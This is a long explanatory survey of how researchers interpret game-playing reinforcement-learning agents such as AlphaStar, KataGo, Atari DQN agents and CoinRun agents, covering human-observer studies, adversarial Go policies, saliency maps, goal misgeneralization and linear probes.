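The best-known sceptical reading is *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), by orthonormal, a pseudonymous author on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Orthonormal argued that AlphaStar had a few solid build orders and superb unit control but no representation of causal thinking. A person may avoid a plan after working out how the opponent could punish it. In AlphaStar's league, an agent that discovered how to punish the plan would beat the agents that used it, and training would replace them with agents that did something else. The remaining agents would avoid the plan without having represented the reason.

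orthonormal drew two predictions from this. AlphaStar should respond badly to strategies that never arose in the league, and it should seldom adapt its strategy to what it scouts. The replays seemed to bear both out. The Zerg agents mostly relied on early attacks, which are easy to stop if the defender expects them. The agents for the other two races had therefore hardly practised against a Zerg player who builds up for a long game, and they did worse against human Zerg players than against other opponents.

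Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, questioned whether this kind of training implies a lack of causal reasoning. He replied that causal reasoning is just another type of computation, and that a search through possible network weights could eventually find it, though perhaps only with a great deal of computation. He pointed to the policy network of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, which plays at a professional level without any tree search, even in positions that never came up in training. He asked what distinguishes such play from a rule of the form "if I see X, I do Y". Another commenter accepted that this was possible but argued that current architectures would need a prohibitive amount of computation to produce a competent general causal reasoner.

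Christiano's argument shows that AlphaStar could have learned to reason about consequences, but not whether it did. The replays do not show this either, because each of the famous mistakes has several possible internal causes.

In one game, AlphaStar surrounded the units it was producing with its own factories, trapping them. Terran factories can lift off and fly, which would have opened a gap. AlphaStar instead destroyed one of the buildings and began to rebuild it before the units could get out. The network may not have represented that buildings block movement. Or it may have represented the obstruction, which would explain why it destroyed the building, but no longer done so when it chose where to build next. Commenters traced the replay to a version from the middle of training, so the incident is also poor evidence about the final agent.

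Human Terran players often block the entrance to their base with supply depots, which they can lower to let their own units through and raise to keep enemies out. One viewer noticed that AlphaStar built depots near the entrance but left gaps, and sometimes raised them only after enemy units had run inside. It may have copied both habits from human replays without representing what a wall is for. But an agent that did represent the purpose could make the same mistakes. It could leave gaps because the position of any single depot has little effect on the result of a match, so training provides only a weak signal about exact placement. It could raise the depots late because it didn't look in time to see the attack.

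The clearest change of mind was about scouting, which in StarCraft usually means looking at the opponent's buildings to learn what units will come later. One commenter wrote that AlphaStar reacted to approaching units but did not scout buildings. The commenter withdrew the claim after watching a broadcast in which TLO and Oriol Vinyals, who led the AlphaStar project, went through examples. In one, AlphaStar checked whether its opponent had built a lair, a building that gives Zerg players access to more advanced units. In another, it tried to hide a building of its own. Vinyals and TLO still considered scouting one of AlphaStar's weaker skills.

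AlphaStar may have scouted poorly because it had no estimate of what it could not see. It may also have had such an estimate but never learned alternative build orders to switch to, which would make scouting of little use. The counterexamples are just as ambiguous, since AlphaStar may have checked for a lair to update a belief about the enemy's plans or because it was repeating a routine from the human replays.

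Skilful play can also leave it unclear how an agent represents the game. DeepMind reported that league agents learned to build more workers than a base normally needs, and some viewers took this as preparation for raids. Other agents in the league sacrificed flying units to kill an opponent's workers. Against these opponents, agents with spare workers would win more often whether or not they represented the possibility of a raid.

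After the Serral matches, orthonormal withdrew a prediction that DeepMind was giving up on the game but kept the assessment of AlphaStar's reasoning. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack even after Serral's late-game army had destroyed them. It may not have recognised how the opposing army had changed, or it may have recognised the change but had no learned response because the league's Zerg agents rarely played that way. The second kind of explanation, which orthonormal favoured, attributes the behaviour to gaps in AlphaStar's training and is compatible with AlphaStar having a detailed model of the situation.

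### Experiments with human observers

In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) asked 20 StarCraft II players, working in pairs, to study a 16-minute replay and make sense of an AI agent's decisions. Both players in the replay were human professionals, but the participants generally believed that one was an AI. One participant attributed that player's rapid clicking to its programming.

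The pairs wrote down every decision they considered critical to the outcome. Eight of the ten pairs included founding new bases, but only one pair noted all eight times it happened. In eight of the nine omissions the researchers examined, fighting or the prospect of it had distracted the participants. The pairs also rarely noted scouting once the battles had begun, although both players continued to scout. A viewer who reports that an agent stopped scouting may therefore have been looking elsewhere.

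The participants spent most of their effort working out what was going on. Of the 202 questions they asked aloud, 148 were about what a player had done or the state of the game, and only 21 were about why a player had or had not done something. In *How the Experts Do It*, Dodge, Penney and colleagues (2017) studied professional commentators' methods as a possible model for automated explanations. Commentators had similar priorities to the participants. In two matches that Penney and colleagues analysed, about half of the commentators' explanations answered "what" questions.

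Nobody in that experiment knew the real reasons for the players' decisions, so it could not measure whether people inferred them correctly. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, solved this problem by writing the rules that determined when an AI would fail. Their participants defended a base in a small StarCraft II game and could choose when to hand over some of the units to a trained AI helper. The rules, which were hidden from participants, made the helper fail in about a third of the attacks. Under one rule, it stopped shooting and only walked towards the enemy whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quarter of the map and the number of friendly marines was odd.

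The participants had 50 to 100 hours of experience with StarCraft II and good reason to work out when the helper was reliable. Even so, the researchers found no evidence that participants' understanding or results improved significantly when they only played alongside it. Some said it was scared of big enemies, and others credited it with goals and tactics when it was only attacking whatever was nearest. Understanding and results improved once participants received explanations generated from a causal model of the helper's choices, and some then lured enemies away from the places where it would fail. Others rejected correct explanations on the grounds that no human would fail that way.

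In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested how well people could predict an agent's actions. They divided 120 people into four groups of 30 and showed them clips of the agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions. One group only watched, while the others also received some form of explanation. Everyone then saw eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0, so a person who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

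Participants who only watched averaged 8.53, while those who received the most successful explanations, which described how each action would affect the agent's goals, averaged 10.90. Experience with StarCraft II did not correlate with the scores. But the participants watched only a few short clips, so the result is weak evidence about what an expert could learn from hundreds of games.

Predicting an agent's actions better is also different from knowing its internal states. Madumal and colleagues based the explanations on a causal graph of how actions affect the game, which they drew by hand, and fitted its equations to the agent's recorded experience. With nine game variables and linear equations, the model predicted the agent's actions about 95% of the time, but the study did not test whether the agent's network contained anything similar. The method is still in use. *CausalXRL* (2026)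 let eight experienced players explore an agent for MicroRTS, another simplified strategy game, through causal models trained alongside its recorded play.

### Automated summaries of recorded play

Software can compare thousands of games, and it does not overlook a new base because a battle has started elsewhere. *Beyond Rewards*, by Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, introduced a method that groups recorded games by how the agents behave, without access to rewards or internal states. In one test, three agents could each earn points by climbing any of three hills. Two training runs ended with similar scores, but the method showed that two of the three agents had settled on different hills. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, the method's groups closely matched labels that human experts had assigned.

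Other methods describe individual decisions. Zhang and Yang (2025), in *Tracing Strategic Divergence*, compared professional StarCraft II games with typical lines of play and found that departures often took shape early, on average 8.4% of the way through a match. Experts rated the resulting narratives 4.3 out of 5 for causal coherence, but this rating does not show whether the narratives captured the player's actual reasons. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *BET*, fitted a readable decision tree to the states and actions of StarCraft II agents and used it to flag situations where an agent is likely to err. Researchers can use such summaries to choose which games to examine and which situations to test, but not to distinguish agents whose recorded play is identical.

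### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Druce and colleagues also found an agent's play misleading. They trained a DQN agent on the Atari game Amidar, in which the player moves along a network of paths, marking them while avoiding enemies. The agent usually completed all or most of the first level. It would approach an enemy and turn off at the last moment, which looked like skilful dodging. The researchers then removed enemies, marked some paths in advance or moved the player elsewhere. The score fell sharply every time, even when no enemies were left.

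The agent's failures on a few altered levels ruled out the natural interpretation of its play, that it followed a general rule for avoiding enemies and covering the board. The researchers concluded that it had memorised good actions for familiar situations. But an agent whose network located enemies only on screens that resembled its training might have failed in the same way.

In a large game, the hard part is finding the revealing situations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) automated this task in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. In Go, two players place stones on a board and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time, combines a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning with a tree search that explores possible continuations. "Visits" per move measure the amount of search. The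 researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary made ordinary legal moves, but it could query KataGo's network about any position, so the method was much closer to unlimited querying than to watching matches.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, and the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule. The second adversary lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around a small enemy group and then surrounded the ring. KataGo failed to rescue its stones and typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

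With the passing rule in place, this "cyclic" adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search and 95.7% of games at 4,096 visits, a level at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against KataGo without the rule, it won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move. Yet the adversary lost to amateurs. People, including many professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of no one who had exploited the weakness before. One of the researchers, an expert player, then learned the strategy from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer.

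In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from cyclic positions. By May 2023, a new version won all 50 test games against the original adversary with only 32 visits. But after further training against such versions, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions and two other defences: nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, and a new Go program built on a different network architecture, a vision transformer. In the table, the first two results come from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

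| Defence | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022 version) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on cyclic positions, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| The same, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
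| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

No defence withstood a newly trained adversary, but the defences made attacks harder. Against the December 2023 version, for example, the cyclic adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, because defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute.

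KataGo's tree search applies the exact rules of Go, which programmers supplied, so these failures cannot come from wrong rules for capturing stones. They come from the network's predictions of which groups will survive. Whatever method the network uses to make these predictions, it works for the shapes that usually arise but fails for rings. KataGo's ordinary matches did not reveal this, because they were consistent with a method that works for every shape.

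It is harder to say what the network lacks. Tseng and colleagues conclude that Go programs "fail to represent" cyclic shapes, but other explanations also fit. KataGo's developer had suggested that the network judges survival by a local method that does not extend to large groups, and attributed this to its convolutional architecture, which processes the board in small patches. The transformer's defeat is evidence against the architecture being the cause, but a transformer could also have learned a method that fails on rings. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, a post about the attacks, one commenter suggested that some of them place the damage so many moves ahead that the network does not detect it. KataGo's developer replied there that most of the supposedly different attacks are still cyclic.

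In the "gift" attack, KataGo gives away two stones in a position where a rule against repeating earlier board positions then prevents it from recapturing. This does not show that KataGo fails to understand the rule, because its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, and the gift would not have helped KataGo even if the rule had not applied.

The network may also detect the ring but misjudge it. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations in a cyclic position with those in a position where changing one stone broke the cycle, and a few groups of activations in the 26th layer differed strongly. Training on cyclic positions altered the same activations in a similar way. Part of the network therefore responds differently to a ring and a broken ring, even though KataGo plays as if the ring were safe. The comparison does not show whether those activations encode the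 ring itself or a consequence of it, such as a mistaken estimate that the group will survive.

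## Saliency maps and state maps in Atari and CoinRun agents

Researchers began examining the activations of game-playing networks well before the attacks on KataGo. They first studied agents that played Atari games, and their first tools were state maps and saliency maps. A state map plots thousands of game situations on a plane, placing situations that produce similar activations close together. A saliency map colours the parts of a single input that most affect the network's output.

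In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) list saliency maps among the current methods for examining trained agents, alongside newer ones such as probes and activation patching. Probes decode a chosen fact from activations, and activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. They also warn of known shortcomings. They do not list state maps, but they propose clustering agents' experiences by internal representation.

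### Grouping an Atari network's activations

Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016), in *Graying the black box*, made state maps of DQN agents for three Atari games. They let each trained agent play and recorded 120,000 game states, along with the 512 activations of the network's last hidden layer in each state. These activations made each state a point in 512-dimensional space. They then used principal component analysis, a standard compression method, to reduce the data to the 50 dimensions along which the points varied most.

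The researchers then applied t-SNE, an algorithm that converts the distances between points into probabilities that two points are neighbours. It arranges the points on a plane so that the new probabilities match the old ones as closely as possible. Points that were close together stay close, but the distance between two remote groups means little. The researchers coloured the points by facts they had chosen, such as the position of the ball, and clicked through the screens in each cluster to work out what they had in common.

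In Breakout, the player uses a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. If the ball digs a tunnel through the wall, it can bounce above the wall and destroy many bricks without the player risking a miss. The map had one group of clusters for digging a tunnel on the left and another for play after the tunnel was open. Once the agent entered the digging clusters, it did not leave them until the tunnel was finished.

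One small cluster came from a bug that sometimes lets the ball through an unfinished tunnel. The network gave these states the same high value as states with a finished tunnel, which the researchers took as evidence that it had learned about the game's dynamics and not only its pixels. But the last hidden layer feeds directly into the estimates of future reward, so states with similar expected reward may cluster together even if the network represents only that reward and nothing about tunnels.

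The map for Seaquest was more informative. The player steers a submarine, shoots enemies and rescues divers, and loses a life by surfacing for air without a diver on board. The agent scored about 5,000 points, against about 100,000 for human experts, and never collected more than two divers. States with a collected diver formed their own clusters, so the network could tell whether it was carrying one, though an observer might have supposed otherwise from its play. The estimated value of these states was no higher than that of others, so the network had not learned that divers were worth much, probably because the reward for rescuing them comes late.

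### Computing a saliency map

Early saliency maps used gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a pixel changed very slightly. Zahavy and colleagues used them to show that DQN's value estimates depended on the displayed score. But gradient maps of Atari agents were often hard to read. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) made a visible change instead, blurring a small patch of the screen and measuring how much the network's output changed.

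Their networks had an LSTM memory and two outputs. The "actor" chose the moves, and the "critic" estimated future reward. To test the patch around pixel (i, j) of a frame I, they computed a modified frame:

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M, pixel by pixel.

A is a blurred copy of the whole frame. M is a mask that is largest at (i, j) and fades away over several pixels, so the modified frame is blurred near (i, j) and unchanged elsewhere. If the ball is in that patch, its position becomes uncertain. The network then processes the modified frame with its memory of earlier frames intact. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the raw scores that it converts into action probabilities, and u′₁, u′₂ and so on are the scores after blurring, the saliency of the patch is

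S = ½ × Σ (uₖ − u′ₖ)², summed over all actions k.

Suppose the scores for "up" and "down" are 2.0 and 0.5. If blurring the ball changes them to 1.0 and 1.1, the ball's saliency is ½ × (1.0² + 0.6²) = 0.68. If blurring an empty corner lowers the "up" score to 1.9 and leaves the other unchanged, the corner's saliency is 0.005. The researchers repeated this at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of an 80 × 80 frame. They made a second map from the change in the critic's estimate.

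### Three agents and the guesses about them

Greydanus and colleagues watched strong agents play Pong, Space Invaders and Breakout before looking at their saliency maps. The Pong agent won more than 95% of its games, often with a shot its opponent could not return. It seemed to lure the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aim for the top. But the map showed that, as the ball approached, the agent's choice of action depended almost entirely on the position of its own paddle, and not on the ball. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of actions that worked because this opponent was fully predictable.

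The map does not establish that conclusion. Blurring the ball in one frame does not remove it from the network's memory of earlier frames, so an agent that had already predicted where the ball would arrive could produce the same map. The researchers did not test their new explanation by changing the opponent.

In Breakout, Greydanus and his colleagues expected the site of a future tunnel to be salient from early in the game. Instead, the critic's map was nearly inactive. Twenty frames later it highlighted the far left of the wall, and it continued to do so for the next 70 frames. In Space Invaders, they had been unsure whether the agent sprayed shots at dense groups or picked out single targets, and the maps suggested that it tracked individual aliens. Greydanus later wrote that all three agents were "doing things differently from we had imagined", although for Space Invaders the paper reports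 uncertainty rather than a wrong guess.

The clearest evidence that behaviour could mislead came from agents built to cheat. The researchers added a row of "hint pixels" at the top of the screen to encode the move a strong expert agent would make. They trained one set of agents to imitate the expert with these hints and a control set with random hints. Both sets matched or beat human scores, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. Saliency maps clearly distinguished the two sets in all three games, because the cheating agents' output depended heavily on the hint pixels.

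Thirty-one students then watched videos of a cheating agent and a control agent playing Breakout and judged which had the more robust strategy. Without saliency maps, 48% chose the cheating agent and 35% the control. With the maps, 26% chose the cheating agent and 58% the control. A designed test, scrambling the hint pixels and watching the score, would also have exposed the cheating, but the tester would have had to suspect those pixels first, whereas the map showed where to look.

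### Changing the game behind the map

The researchers knew what the cheating agents relied on because they had planted it. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) note in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their saliency maps only in this case. For ordinary agents, people had to guess what a bright patch on the map meant.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers made such guesses. In 11 of a set of 90 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the behaviour, but only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could hardly be tested, such as the claim in Zahavy and colleagues' work on Seaquest that the network had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

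Atrey and colleagues suggested stating each claim so that an experiment could refute it: certain objects are salient because the agent has learned a certain representation, which produces a certain behaviour. They tested three such claims using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets experimenters change the game's state. Moving an enemy in Toybox produces an ordinary screen of a different situation, unlike blurring, which produces screens that the game would never display. They used agents without memory and made three types of saliency map for each test.

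The first claim, based on a tunnel appearing bright on the saliency map, was that a Breakout agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright when the whole wall moves sideways, but it became dimmer when the wall moved left and brighter when it moved right. Reflecting the whole scene also changed the pattern. The agent may still have learned something about a tunnel in the usual place, but the evidence did not support a general skill of aiming at tunnels.

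The second test examined the displayed score in Amidar, which was often as salient as the player's figure. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. Performance fell by different amounts, most clearly with the resets and random numbers, but the score's saliency stayed much the same. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered to the network but could not show how the network used it.

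The third test concerned an impression, formed by watching, that enemies in Amidar were more salient when they were near the player, as one would expect of an agent that watches for danger. Over 1,000 frames, there was no substantial correlation between distance and saliency, and moving the enemies nearer or farther away had almost no effect on saliency. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them.

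### Replies and repairs

Huber, Limmer and André (2021) objected in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that Atrey and colleagues had also relied on inspecting maps by eye. They instead measured the accuracy of maps from five methods directly, using DQN agents for four games. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer. A faithful map should then change a lot, but maps made with Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when only the output layer was random. That method's formula adds up changes over all actions, so it partly measures general disturbance to the network's output. When Huber and colleagues counted only the change in the chosen action's score, the maps depended much more on the learned weights.

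In another test, they covered the whole screen and uncovered the pixels each method rated most salient first, to see how quickly the agent's original output returned. No method was best throughout, and the ranking depended on whether they covered the screen with black or noise and whether they measured the agent's value for the situation or its preference for one action over the others. In two games, random maps initially did better than every real method at recovering action preferences from noise.

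Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used saliency maps to track how much saliency each object received during training, rather than to interpret single frames. They added up the saliency of all the pixels belonging to an object and averaged it over a fixed set of frames. In Breakout, bricks ended up with about 60% of the total for DQN and a related algorithm, but only about 20% for two algorithms that learn a policy directly. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, agents trained with the first two algorithms failed almost completely, while the others played on as before. Changing the score display or the wall had no measurable effect on any of the agents.

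This result answers part of Atrey and colleagues' criticism, because a test on the game confirmed the maps' prediction of which change would do damage. It does not show what DQN used the bricks for, which might have been to choose a target or to estimate how much of the game remained.

A map can also look right when the agent's method is wrong. In Pong, the computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle's height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that agents can learn to position their own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that saliency maps of such agents highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. That paper exposed the shortcut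 by altering the game so that the opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent. It adds that a lower score in an altered game does not by itself prove a shortcut, because the agent may adapt badly to change.

Maier and colleagues are working on the missing ground truth for saliency maps. They rebuilt the Atari console as a program that computes gradients and reproduces the original memory and screen exactly on all 64 games tested. Researchers can apply saliency methods to this program and compare the results with its known workings. That would test the methods, but there would still be no ground truth for a trained agent's network.

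### Object features in a CoinRun network

CoinRun is a platform game where the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, usually at the right end of the level. A program generates each level at random, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few routes. In 2020, researchers analysed a CoinRun network that had no memory and received one 64 × 64 image at a time. The player's speed was drawn in one corner of the image.

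They traced the critic's estimate back to a hidden layer instead of to the pixels. For a given image, they scaled that layer's activations from zero to their actual values and tracked how much each one contributed to the estimate. They then combined the layer's channels into a few features and named each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. Several corresponded to objects, including coins, circular saws and enemies moving left. The method could explain individual errors. At one point the estimated chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% because the network had mistaken a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin.

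The researchers checked these labels by editing the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They tested each version on 10,000 levels.

| Network | Deaths from saws | Deaths from enemies moving left | Deaths from enemies moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Without the saw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Without the left-moving enemy feature | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
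| Original, with saws made invisible | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made saws far deadlier but left the agent's other abilities intact, so the network used that feature to avoid saws. This is much stronger evidence than a bright patch on a map. But invisible saws killed the agent more than twice as often as visible saws did after the feature was removed, so the network had other ways of detecting saws that the analysis had missed.

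The researchers also proposed that features become interpretable when training is diverse enough. They trained networks on between 100 and 100,000 levels, and two of them rated the features. On average, they judged 20% of the features interpretable in networks trained on 100 levels and 84% in those trained on 100,000, while success on new levels rose from about 63% to 99%. A network that has memorised its levels can rely on background details that mean nothing to a person, but one that must cope with new levels has to recognise saws and enemies. The ratings were subjective and not fully blind, and the researchers called the hypothesis highly unproven. The hypothesis also applies separately to each level of abstraction. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects but not their appearance or the laws of motion, and the interpretable features were almost all about objects.

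### Moving the coin

Success on varied levels did not show what the agents were trying to reach. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained CoinRun agents on random levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The coin was the agents' only source of reward, and they reached it reliably. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles competently.

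A high score in this test may not mean that the agent sought the coin. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard trained agent collected the moved coin in 59% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.5%, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive.

Varying the coin's position more during training largely solved the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels helped greatly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere.

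The original agents might have learned to move right, or they might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall permeable, the agents ran through it in all 114 cases, so the part of the network that chose the moves had learned to keep going right. The critic, which estimated success, had instead come to depend on the end of the level. Its estimate was highest just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference at any stage of the level.

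Watching the agent play ordinary levels could never have revealed this, because running right, reaching the wall and seeking the coin all lead to the same place. A state map would have had the same problem, because even if it had shown a cluster for the end of the level, every screen in that cluster would have contained both the wall and the coin.

Langosco and colleagues' saliency map of the critic highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, which could have served as a warning. But the map would also have suggested the wrong explanation of the agent's moves, since the actor did not stop at the wall. The 2020 analysis had found a coin feature in a similar network, and an optimistic reader might have inferred that the agent wanted coins. The researchers had noticed the ambiguity. Because coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, a network could raise its value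 estimate by 1% for each, or raise it by 3% for the coin and lower it by 1% for the wall, with much the same result.

Direct queries could have shown, without any new games, whether the critic's estimate depended on the coin. Researchers could have erased the coin from images of the end of a level and checked whether the estimate fell. The same query to the actor would have shown whether its next move depended on the coin. Editing the weights to remove the coin feature would have been another useful test, though the saw experiment shows that a network may have a second way to detect the same object. All of these tests require someone to suspect first that the coin matters, which they could do by studying the maps or by noticing that the coin never moved.

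### Where maps of the input run out

Everything that mattered in the CoinRun tests was on the screen. In StarCraft II, the fog of war can hide an army. A saliency map scores only parts of the current input, so it cannot score the hidden army. If the agent remembers the army, that information is in its hidden state, which does not change when the current frame is blurred. An empty patch of map might be salient, but that would be as ambiguous as the agent retreating from the patch.

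Greydanus and colleagues made a first attempt to measure the role of memory. They reduced the LSTM's stored values by 1% and recorded how much the actor's output changed. In Pong and Breakout, the effect was greatest just before the ball met the paddle, but they cautioned that the agent might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The test also measured only how much the memory mattered, not what it contained, such as the ball's speed or expected landing point. Atrey and colleagues' method of changing the game state has a related problem when agents have memory, because the effects of repeated changes persist in that memory.

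An agent's plans are equally hard to read from a saliency map. If an enemy base strongly affects the agent's next action, the agent may intend to attack it, expect an attack from it or be using it to judge who is winning.

Saliency methods that blur neighbouring pixels also cannot be applied to AlphaStar's list of units. Researchers could delete a unit from the list and measure the effect, but only for units that the agent can currently see. Sieusahai and Guzdial (2021), in *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain*, also point out that a person has to inspect saliency maps frame by frame, which does not scale. A single Dota 2 game would produce thousands of them. They instead converted each Atari screen into a list of objects and fitted a decision tree to the agent's choices, but they expected that even finding the objects would need further work for Dota 2 or StarCraft.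 Such a tree also describes only what the agent does, so researchers have to decode a large agent's hidden state to find out what it remembers about units it can no longer see.

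## Decoding the game situation from the memory of large agents

Researchers usually decode an agent's hidden state with a probe, a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen fact from the agent's activations. The agent's weights stay fixed during this training. If the probe predicts the fact accurately in new games, the activations must contain information about it.

### Training a probe

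Suppose the question is whether an enemy army stands behind a certain hill. The researchers let the agent play many games and save its hidden state h at every step. They label each saved state with the true answer, which the game engine holds even when fog of war hides it from the agent. A linear probe then estimates the probability that the answer is yes:

p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

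The vector w contains one weight for each activation, and b is a constant. If h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (1, 0.5, −1) and b = 0, the weighted sum is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the probability is 0.73. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. For a question with several possible answers, the probe computes one weighted sum per answer and selects the answer with the largest sum.

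A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations. Researchers value this limit because, as Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) explain in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, such a probe can predict a complicated function of the input only if the network has already converted it into a simple form. A nonlinear probe, usually a small network of fully connected layers called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has an extra layer of its own. It can find information that a linear probe misses, but it may have computed some of that information itself.

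The split between training and test data also matters. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), a study of a network trained on sequences of Othello moves, randomly assigned 80% of the saved states to training and 20% to validation. In a video game with many observations per second, a random split like this would put almost identical moments in both sets, and a probe could score well by recognising moments very similar to those in its training data. Keeping all the data from each game in the same set avoids this problem.

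### Two controls

A probe's high accuracy on new games may reveal little about the agent if the fact it predicts is obvious from the input. One control is a baseline that predicts the same fact from the observations alone. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play* (2026) reports such a baseline for language models playing repeated games. A linear baseline given the payoffs and all earlier actions predicted the opponent's strategy almost as well as a probe of the model's activations did, so the probe's success there is weak evidence that the model had inferred the strategy. The baseline did no better than chance at predicting the opponent's type or the game's Nash equilibrium (strategies from which neither player would gain by deviating alone), while the probe did much better.

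The baseline decoder, which reads the agent's history, has to be about as simple as the probe, which reads its memory. An agent computes its memory from what it has observed and done, so a powerful enough decoder with the full history could always match the probe. If the probe does better than an equally simple baseline, the network has put the fact into a more accessible form. Comparing the probe with a baseline that receives only the current observation shows instead whether the memory contains anything that is no longer in view.

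The other control is an untrained copy of the network. A recurrent network with random weights still mixes new inputs with traces of old ones, and a probe can often extract some facts from the mixture. Training therefore accounts only for how much more accurate the probe is on the trained network than on this copy.

Neither control shows that the agent uses the fact. A probe may pick up something merely correlated with whatever drives the network's output, a problem Davis and colleagues call the "causal gap". They also point out that a probe can only test for facts that somebody has thought to label.

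### The Capture the Flag agent

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) probed an agent that plays Capture the Flag in the shooting game Quake III Arena. Two teams try to take the flag from each other's base and carry it home. A flag carrier who is tagged drops the flag, which is then "stray" until a player touches it. The agent sees a small first-person image 15 times a second. Each game takes place on a new, randomly generated map, and the agent has to keep track of teammates, opponents and flags that are out of sight. Its memory consists of an external store and two LSTMs, one updated at every step and the other at longer intervals. After about 450,000 training games, pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of human players.

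Jaderberg and colleagues counted the agent as knowing a fact if a linear probe could decode it from the hidden state accurately enough. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?" and "Did I see my teammate recently?", and asked each about five moments from 20 frames in the past to 20 frames in the future, which gave 200 facts. They trained the probes on 4.5 million game situations, using two thirds of the games at a time and testing on the remaining third, and rotated the thirds.

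The researchers scored each probe by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" situation than to a randomly chosen "no" situation. Guessing scores 50%. Probes for whether both flags were stray scored 91% on the full agent and 70% on a weaker agent trained by self-play. The researchers also probed an untrained copy of the agent and the agent at several stages of training. Information about the agent's own base became decodable first, then information about the opponent's base and picking up the flag, and later information about tagging and the teammate's situation.

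These comparisons show that training made the facts easier to decode, but not how much of the decoded knowledge came from memory, because the game displays flag status on the screen and the researchers did not report probing the image alone. The facts about the future are also easy to predict, since twenty frames last little more than a second at most, and an agent already at the door of the enemy base will soon be inside whether or not it has a plan.

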